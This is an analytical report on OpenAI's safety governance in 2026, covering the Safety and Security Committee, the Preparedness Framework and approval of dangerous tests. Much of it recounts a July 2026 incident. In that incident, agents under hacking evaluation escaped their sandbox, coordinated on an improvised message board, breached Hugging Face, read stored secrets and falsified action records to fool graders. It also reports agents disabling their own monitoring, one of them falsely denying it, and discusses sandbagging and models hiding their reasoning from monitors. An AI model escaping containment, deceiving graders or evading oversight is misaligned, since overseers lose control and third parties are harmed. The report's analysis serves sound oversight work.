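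The committee lacks staff, but it could have its own analysts if the Foundation's board wanted that. The Foundation could afford them, since its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. Under the California agreement, the company must also lend the Foundation the employees and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Borrowed employees would be a weaker substitute for the committee's own analysts, because they would be checking the work of managers they would later return to.

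The committee may also get information from outside experts. When OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, it promised to consult experts including Rob Joyce and John Carlin, both former cybersecurity officials. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from four outside organisations who examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. If their findings go directly to the committee, it will have evidence not prepared by management.

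### Whether it is a real check

Kolter described the committee's work to the Associated Press soon after the restructuring. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that the committee's remit went well beyond catastrophic risks. Kolter's examples included an agent that leaks data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights, models that help people develop bioweapons, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. Kolter said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

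Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter revealed that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said OpenAI had not resisted.

The two delayed releases are the best evidence that the committee is a real check. They are also at least some evidence against the claim of a critic named Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the restructuring went through that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Even Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with its commitment on the committee's power to halt releases.

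But Kolter spoke of requests both times, while the agreements authorize the committee to impose requirements. A powerful committee may only need to ask, so his wording doesn't show that the committee is weak. Still, the public record contains no case in which management refused a request and the committee had to insist. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay could mean a week's wait for a missing test result or three months of work on safeguards.

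Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could be just words on paper. Calvin was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and four others signed the campaign's review, which found no evidence of such staff. The signatories are critics of OpenAI, but OpenAI could answer this complaint by naming any staff the committee has.

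Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee is most effective just before a release. It evidently conducts a final review, and the launch waits while members get answers to their questions. OpenAI has described no similar step before a training run or a dangerous test. After the Hugging Face breach, it said that the committee would oversee the investigation. There is no public record of whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures while there was still time to stop the tests.

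## What starts a safety review, and whether risky tests need one

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety review starts with any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks at that threshold. Many dangerous tests take place before deployment, so it matters whether they start a review too.

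### Which deployments count

Section 3.2 of the framework gives four examples of deployments that it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally
- any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, including a significant agent that only staff use
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, if the change makes the earlier reports out of date
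- a minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

OpenAI has a separate rule for models still in training. If its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and apply the framework to it.

A product launch is obvious to staff, but the other triggers depend on someone noticing a change and judging it to be large. The rule on unexpected gains is the weakest, because staff mostly discover such gains by testing, and OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures on a model derived from one it has found to be below High. It makes an exception if there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly, but staff may have no such reason unless they test the model.

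When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. But nobody has a stated duty to bring doubtful cases to the SAG, and an engineer who feels sure that an update is minor won't see it as doubtful.

### One model, four events

Larch is an invented model that writes code and is good at finding security flaws. In this example, none of OpenAI's earlier models reached the High threshold in cybersecurity.

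The rules clearly require the whole sequence, from the automated tests to OpenAI Leadership's decision, to come before Larch's public launch.

Some weeks before the launch, OpenAI wants to give Larch to its own engineers as a coding agent. If Larch is a significant agent and a substantial advance, the framework requires the same tests and report before staff start using it. The safeguards may be lighter, because for a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's table of thresholds limits the requirement for protection against the model acting on its own to "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI doesn't define large-scale, and a trial with thirty engineers might not count. But the framework also says that a High model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so the SAG could insist on them for the trial too. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers some internal use,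 but only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Earlier still, when Larch is halfway through training, OpenAI has to apply the framework to a checkpoint only if its forecasts justify it. The framework does not specify who makes the forecast or when. If staff expect Larch to reach Critical, they must add safeguards during development, and the SAG can ask for a deep dive once automated tests show the model getting close. If they expect it to reach High at most, training can continue under stronger security controls, and the SAG may not see a report on Larch until launch approaches.

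OpenAI has since proposed a stricter approach to training that doesn't wait for a forecast. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices when it published the guidelines.

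The last event is a hacking test. While training continues, staff give hacking tools to a version of Larch that hardly ever refuses and run it on a practice network. Under the framework, this test provides evidence for the Capabilities Report, so the SAG gets involved after the test has finished, when it reads the results.

### Whether anything makes the test itself subject to approval

Section 3.2 does not include hacking tests among its examples, and no other clause of the framework requires anyone to approve one, though some provisions come close to requiring it.

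Under the security controls for High models, access to a model "may require additional approvals", and more than one person should approve a change to critical infrastructure. A tester might therefore need one approval to access Larch and another to alter the network, but neither approver has to consider what a version of Larch without refusals could do with those tools on that network. These controls are also mandatory only for High models, and the test is meant to determine whether Larch is one.

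The rule that Critical models need safeguards during development must also cover testing. It sets a standard for the test but doesn't name anyone to check beforehand that staff have met it.

The SAG could perhaps close the gap itself by ruling that tests in which an agent runs with tools on OpenAI's network count as internal deployments. Such tests would then need review without any change to the framework. An agent in one of these tests looks a lot like an agent "deployed only internally", and the SAG makes the final decision in doubtful cases. But this ruling would stretch the rule, because the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model, and a test is something staff do with a model. The SAG would also be asking for a Capabilities Report before the test that supplies much of the report's content.

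OpenAI may have unpublished internal rules for approving tests. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents in an ongoing evaluation were using an improvised message board to move through its network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI promised to review the incident with the SSC and the SAG after completing its own review.

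The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November, which take place between stages, leave the same gap. OpenAI includes testing in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model, in the research stage, so a dangerous test can still come before the first review. OpenAI is not unusual in this. The timing rules that METR describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are meant to ensure that tests happen.

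### Why the first dangerous test may be the least protected

Even a company that follows such a framework to the letter can run into a circular problem. The argument goes like this:

1. The safeguards a model must have depend on how capable it is.
2. The company finds out how capable the model is by testing it.
3. To show the full extent of a dangerous ability, a test has to let the model use that ability, with few refusals and good tools.
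4. Before the first such test, staff must therefore choose safeguards without knowing the result, and they will probably start from what was enough for the previous model.
5. If the new model is much stronger, its first dangerous test may run under safeguards chosen for a weaker one.

The July breach fits this pattern. The models under test included an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. All of them had reduced refusals for hacking tasks. The breach doesn't prove the argument, since a weaker model might have escaped from the same sandbox.

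The third premise is much stronger for hacking than for biology. A model that breaks out of a test network has already taken a harmful action, whereas a model that tells a tester how to grow a pathogen has hurt nobody, because someone would still have to grow it in a laboratory. The difference is smaller when testers connect a biology model to tools that can order materials.

Whether safeguards depend on a measurement of the model is partly a company's choice, because it could hold every test environment to its strictest standard, whichever model is inside. OpenAI has partly done this. In August 2026 it required its strictest security for workloads involving Astra or its specialised cyber models, and for all other cyber-related work, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also required live monitoring of every evaluation in which a model at least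 as capable as Sol uses tools. Until then it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run with tools.

The strict approach is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. The approach also stops working if a model is strong enough to defeat the strictest standard the company knows how to build.

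The second premise is too strong, because a company can learn something about a model before it runs the dangerous test. Three ways to avoid the problem depend on this.

#### Forecasts

Staff can predict a model's hacking ability from the computing power used in training, its scores on ordinary programming tests and the record of earlier models. OpenAI already relies on forecasts to choose checkpoints and to prepare for Critical models. A forecast used to choose the conditions of a test only has to avoid being too low, which is easier than being accurate.

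Predicting when a model will gain a new capability is still hard. OpenAI explains in its framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a prediction based on the amount of training could miss a jump. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it cited internal evaluations from "over the past few days" and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement did not mention an earlier forecast.

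#### Treating a threshold as crossed

When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the threshold as crossed, as it did with Astra. This is a cautious way to read test results. To break the circle, staff would have to apply the same practice before the test, by presuming that each new frontier model is one class above the last until they have evidence that it isn't.

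Under the framework as written, presuming that a model was Critical could halt its development, which would give staff a strong reason to decide that they could rule Critical out. It would be better to apply the presumption only to the conditions of the test. A false alarm would then require a tighter sandbox and some engineers' time, but training would continue.

Staff could also run the safest tests first. The Frontier Governance Framework notes that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out even though they cannot show that a model has reached it. A written exam on security flaws, with no tools and no network, might do this for Larch. If Larch did well, staff could move on to what the Preparedness Framework calls canary evaluations, which check whether a model can get past simpler, easier-to-exploit versions of the company's security controls. A model that escapes from the easy version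 is a warning about the real one. (The easy version has to sit inside something stronger, or the canary evaluation becomes the accident.)

The main weakness of this sequence is sandbagging, OpenAI's term for a model performing differently in tests than in real conditions. A model that deliberately did badly on the early tests would reach the dangerous test under weak safeguards. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability, which is again a presumption.

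#### A safety margin between tests

A company can also test often and act before the model reaches the threshold. Suppose that *c* is the model's measured capability, *u* is the amount by which the test may have understated it, and *g* is the most that the model could gain before the next test. The current safeguards remain adequate until then if

*c* + *u* + *g* < *T*,

where *T* is the capability at which those safeguards stop being enough. If the threshold is 100 and Larch scores 70, with 10 points for understatement and 15 for further gains, the total is 95 and training can go on. At the next test Larch scores 80. The same allowances now give 105, so staff must strengthen the safeguards first or test again sooner.

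If the steps are small enough, each dangerous test involves a model only slightly stronger than one staff have already tested. The method fails if capability jumps, because the company has to estimate *g* in advance, which is again a forecast. Capability also doesn't fall on a single scale, so any real margin would be rougher than this one.

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in the Frontier Governance Framework but doesn't specify their size or set a fixed interval between tests. In the 2023 beta of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to run evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, more than doubled. There was a reason to change this rule, since one based on compute alone would miss some of the gains from reasoning, but OpenAI dropped the interval in Version 2 without replacing it.

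If a company could have only one of the three, I would choose the presumption, because it still works when there is no forecast. In practice, a company should have all three. Each requires a person to make a judgment before the test starts.

### How biology laboratories and penetration testers handle approval

In *What went wrong*, CNN's account of the July breach, Gold wrote that "when biologists experiment on dangerous viruses, they do so under strict regulations", while no such rules stop AI agents from escaping. The biological rules are more selective than Gold's comparison suggests, which makes them a more useful model.

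The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets conditions for genetic engineering at institutions that receive its funding for such work. The 2024 *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* sort experiments by risk. Some are exempt. For others, the researcher notifies the institutional biosafety committee when the work begins. For riskier ones, such as many experiments that modify disease-causing organisms, the researcher must describe the planned containment and wait for the committee's approval. A small number also need NIH approval.

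The committee must have at least five members, and at least two must have no other connection to the institution. Members cannot help approve a project they are working on. Giving OpenAI's SAG the power to approve tests would not by itself create the same independence.

Biologists face the circular problem too, because nobody can measure how dangerous a new organism is before making it. The NIH Guidelines start from the known risk of the parent organism. For an organism assembled from several sources, they suggest first considering the riskiest source. This approach presumes danger before anyone has measured it. It needs adjusting for AI, because developers train a new model to be more capable than its parent. The sensible starting point is to presume a risk level one step above the previous model's.

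Penetration testing, in which an organisation has people try to break into its own systems, is closer to what OpenAI was doing in July. The usual safeguard is a document called the rules of engagement. According to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parties settle this document before the test, and it authorises testers to carry out defined activities without further permission. The guide's template covers the target systems, the schedule, the criteria for halting the test and the signatures. The guide is advisory, but testers have their own reasons to want a signature, since breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in the United States and many other countries.

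In an opinion piece on the breach, Blanchette argues from this practice that OpenAI could authorise a test of its own environment but not of Hugging Face's. That is correct, and it explains how Hugging Face was wronged, but a signed document might not have prevented the attack. A human tester reads the scope and stops at the boundary. As Blanchette also points out, an AI agent pursuing a goal may treat the boundary as an obstacle to get around, so the company running the test has to enforce the scope through the network itself.

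The document would still be useful to the people running the test. To write it, they would have to list the systems the model could reach if the sandbox failed, and decide in advance what would make them stop. OpenAI adopted such a stopping rule in August. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is better than leaving on-call staff to decide from scratch whether something looks serious enough to stop the test.

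### Whether dangerous tests should need approval

One objection to requiring committee review of every test is that labs run too many. Staff may run automated evaluations on many successive checkpoints. If each run had to wait for a committee, the committee would either delay testing or start approving everything without reading it.

But only a few kinds of test need approval. A reasonable rule would require it when a model with reduced refusals can run code or use hacking tools, and is also either stronger than any model already tested in that environment or able to reach a network outside it. A multiple-choice biology exam would not need approval, nor would a repeat of a hacking test that a reviewer had already approved for a model of the same strength. As in biology and penetration testing, one approval could cover a series of runs within stated limits.

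OpenAI's review of its paused research workloads after the breach showed that case-by-case checks are possible, at least for a while. The review took weeks and left many Astra workloads on hold. Much of this disruption came from rebuilding the environments, however, and a company that had checked them beforehand would have had less to rebuild in a hurry.

A better objection is that delay can hide danger, because the company doesn't know what its model can do until someone runs the test. If training and internal use continue while a request awaits approval, the approval rule has made things worse. The rule also gives teams a reason to avoid the wait by running a weaker test and reporting a reassuring result. OpenAI seems to have recognised that delaying safety work can do harm, since it moved safety and alignment workloads to its new environments first.

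A deadline would solve part of this. The reviewer could have, for example, two working days, and if the test wasn't approved by then, the model could not move on to further training or wider internal use. Waiting would then delay the company without leaving it exposed to a danger it hadn't measured. The rule would need exceptions for urgent tests, such as when staff suspect that a model already in use has acquired a dangerous ability. The incentive to run weaker tests is harder to remove, and I don't think an approval rule can do it alone, because someone also has to check that the tests were strong enough.

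A review might also miss the problem. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that the models got out in July through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. A reviewer wouldn't have known about it either, but could still have asked why a model with hacking tools had any route to the internet, or what would happen if the sandbox failed. Ji suggested more drastic isolation, with engineers travelling to a data centre and plugging in directly, and a manual way to cut a model's network access. A reviewer could have required either.

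*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2023 version, proposed that four groups should all have to agree before a risky deployment or further training past a checkpoint, and that each should have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. It gave the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers advised against the launch but could not veto it. Four approvals seem excessive for a test that may last an afternoon. Approval from one named person outside the testing team would be enough, provided that several people could stop the test once it was running.

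OpenAI's changes in 2026 mostly set conditions for tests, such as isolation and monitoring, and don't name an approver. Conditions probably do more good than requiring approval, because they apply to every run and nobody has to remember to ask. But an approver should still decide whether the conditions are strict enough for a model unlike any before it. OpenAI's September guidelines come close to this when they recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the company's own sandboxes, "subject to a safety analysis", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the same requirement would make sense for any dangerous test.

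An approval rule would also have to cover tests outside the company. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking evaluations by two external partners. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach, but the models also had reduced safeguards. OpenAI cannot inspect every partner's network, and in August it offered its partners "recommended" security controls. Because it decides who receives a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, it could require partners to adopt those controls first.

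## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, but OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks.

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two METR staff wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

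### The warnings before the breach

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note on an internal service, asking other agents for help. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, creating a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. That day, agents used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI considers this work unrelated to the July breach.

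An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around this time. OpenAI does not disclose which team it was, whom the team told, or whether the team could stop a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the technical report, lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes of the breach.

The second warning was the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff let a hacking evaluation continue. They had a plausible excuse, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But they had also worked out that the agents were using an improvised message board that was not part of the test. OpenAI writes that the staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". This suggests that the final decision was someone else's, but OpenAI does not identify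 who received the advice. The blog post does not mention this alert.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the internal service offline. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

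This was the best chance to prevent the breach, because the work had already stopped and someone had to approve restarting it. OpenAI has not named that person or published the conditions for restarting. It admits that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident, although one team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had traced it in June. The leaders repaired the software without knowing that agents had been using it to communicate for almost eight weeks. Knowing this would have given them a reason to investigate the agents too.

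OpenAI's two accounts, published the same day, differ slightly on how serious the delay in responding was. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The evidence better supports the blog post's wording.

### The breach and its discovery

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used a new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but OpenAI was not running the software that checks such reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI staff could have stopped the evaluation but did not know they needed to.

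Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and credentials for OpenAI's security tools.

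On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials after the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

The notice came quickly after the alarm, but nine days after the intrusion began. It also depended partly on luck, because this alarm would not have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July. Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI anyway, because its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

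Stopping the main model took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving its model family, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version in that family. Anyone with the authority to stop a model also needs a complete list of where it is running, which OpenAI evidently did not have.

### Who approved the tests

OpenAI does not identify who authorised the tests, and its technical report does not indicate whether the SAG or the SSC reviewed them beforehand. OpenAI mentions the two bodies only in a paragraph near the end of the report, where it writes that the investigation and the fixes "have been subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes" but gives no date for that review.

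The SSC was involved by 24 July, within four days of OpenAI's discovery, and perhaps sooner. That day, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI has given no comparable date for the SAG. Senior executives received regular reports during the company-wide response that followed the July alarm. The public record does not show whether anyone in these groups had heard about the warnings in May, June or early July.

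METR could not fill this gap, because its agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the design of the test contributed

None of these is about approval. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the company's response to the breach.

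Within those limits, METR had good access. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

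METR depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. It acknowledges that these pressures affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing, but stands by its conclusions. It also had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

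METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts to fool the automated grader. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two organisations may have been looking at different records. A safety committee reviewing an incident would want to know which of its own records the agents could alter.

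According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. Investigators would learn much more about the agents that way, but to find out who approved a test, they would also need the company's internal messages and permission to question managers.

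State governments may have a better chance of getting those. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Security specialists thought the report left open questions about the controls and governance structures the industry should adopt, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

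### Whether the tests were routine

OpenAI describes the work as "routine testing", which is fair in one sense, because the company regularly measures its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, as its Preparedness Framework requires. The evaluation, ExploitGym, is a published set of 898 hacking problems. Nobody had asked the agents for anything like an attack on another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, but METR reports that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target.

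The conditions were much less ordinary:

- OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few staff used it.
- Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the problems, and ExploitGym's creators thought that 30% to 40% of its targets might be impossible to exploit in the intended way. Those 198 problems made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
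- The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, by METR's count.

Most importantly, agents in an earlier run of the same evaluation had taken over an internal service. The company restarted the evaluation the day after engineers rebuilt what that run had damaged, so the new run was not routine, even if the company had run the evaluation many times before.

The word may still accurately describe how staff saw the test. If they thought of it as routine, they had little reason to ask anyone senior for permission. They also had little reason to ask under the framework, because the clearest trigger for a review by the SAG is a planned release, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model.

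The model's danger level could have been another trigger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that some AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That rating would have required safeguards during development. The agents found and exploited unknown flaws without human help, but it is debatable whether one company's servers count as the many well-defended critical systems in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI gives no rating for the research model in its technical report, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had assessed it against the threshold before the test.

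### Why nobody was monitoring the main model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. In its written account, OpenAI put more emphasis on its monitoring priorities, which before the breach were internal coding agents and training runs.

The two explanations fit together, since a company will usually watch the work it thinks is riskiest. Underestimating the model is a believable mistake in May but much harder to accept for 7 July. By then, responders knew about the takeover of the internal service, and on-call staff had linked suspicious activity there to the same evaluation. Perhaps the people who knew this never told the people who decided what to monitor. If so, the problem was a failure to pass on information, which better predictions of the model's ability would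 not have fixed.

Even without those warnings, a low estimate of a model's ability was a poor reason to leave this test unwatched, because the test was meant to check such estimates. OpenAI had been more careful with another internal model. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes the company's account of how, during "limited, monitored internal use", it caught unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had missed.

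OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and the people who received the one on 27 June let the evaluation run.

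### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI described them as a response to both the breach and the abilities of Astra, the model whose development it had partly paused. Most of the safeguards are conditions on the work or instructions for staff on responding to an alarm.

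| Change | When it acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access | Before a test | Nobody named |
| Case-by-case conditions for restarting paused work | Before a test resumes | Nobody named |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | During a test | Required in every case |
| A pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | After an alarm | The safety, security and research teams |
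| A protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour | After an alarm | OpenAI has promised to specify |
| Safety reviews between stages, described in November 2026 | After research-stage testing, before internal use or release | The company, with SAG review optional |

The monitoring rule would have made the biggest difference in July. Software checks a model's reasoning and actions, which takes about 20% more computing power, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of detection if everything works. On 19 July, responders didn't begin stopping the runs until more than five hours after the alert, and the agents had started reading the stored secrets in the third hour.

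For now, the pause depends on people, although CyberScoop described it as automatic. OpenAI writes that the teams are "expected" to pause the work, and the company is still building tools to end an evaluation when nobody answers an alert.

The monitoring also depends on models continuing to reason openly, as they did in July. METR found that agents put great effort into falsifying records of their actions but little into disguising their reasoning. It suspects this may be partly because OpenAI tries not to train models on what they write in their reasoning. A future model that hid its intentions would be much harder to catch this way.

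The escalation protocol would do the most to clarify who is in charge. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond. It also promises to specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. If these rules had been in place on 5 July, a particular person would have been responsible for the decision to resume testing and could have asked what was already known about the agents. By late August, OpenAI had not said publicly who would hold these powers, and much of the protocol was still a plan.

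The conditions on isolation and internet access apply before a test begins and would make a repeat of the July breach less likely. The protocol also covers permission to restart a test after an incident, but none of these changes makes anyone responsible for approving a new dangerous test before it starts.

### Other breaches during tests

Other companies' models also got out. According to Gravestein's *The Great Misalignment*, Anthropic reported up to three such incidents on 30 July, and Meta reported one on 6 August that happened while it was testing an unreleased model. The next day, the Chinese company Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model had escaped from a cybersecurity test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

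These counts don't show which company is the most careless, because a company that checks its old logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The companies' common weakness seems to have been trusting test environments built for less capable models.

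In another case involving OpenAI, one of the company's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

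Hugging Face, by contrast, heard from OpenAI within about a day of the alarm. The three months in the Medicare case are counted from the breach, so they do not show how long OpenAI knew before it told the government. If staff found the breach only in September, the main failure was in monitoring. If they found it earlier, either someone decided to wait or nobody had the job of deciding. The new protocol should help with unclear responsibility, because it is supposed to settle who handles notices to victims.

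In October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. The 30-minute rule doesn't help if an agent has switched off the monitor that would raise the alert.

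## The Astra slowdown of August 2026

On the evening of 6 August 2026, less than three weeks after discovering the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had never before applied its Critical threshold, the strictest rule in its Preparedness Framework, to a model in development. The first customers had access to Astra four weeks after OpenAI reached this conclusion.

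### From the warning to the release

OpenAI published the finding on 7 August. It wrote that it had reached the conclusion the night before, although a later post dates the conclusion to 7 August. It paused any Astra activity that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model. It had also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

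On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally classed Astra as Critical and wrote in the same post that it believed the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

The release began on 3 September. Some cybersecurity customers got Astra first, with other paying customers to follow, but users on the free and cheapest plans got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had taken 26 days to determine that Astra was Critical and two more to start releasing it. Staff had been strengthening the safeguards since early August on the assumption that Astra might be Critical, so the release was less rushed than the two-day gap suggests.

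### Which work stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons, and it is easy to confuse them.

| What stopped | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some of Astra's | To secure the training systems after the breach | After two weeks |
| Astra activities that fell short of the new security controls | The finding of 6 August | Case by case, with many still paused on 18 August |
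| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | To set a higher standard for the training environment and gather more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | OpenAI gave no separate reason | Still on hold on 1 September |

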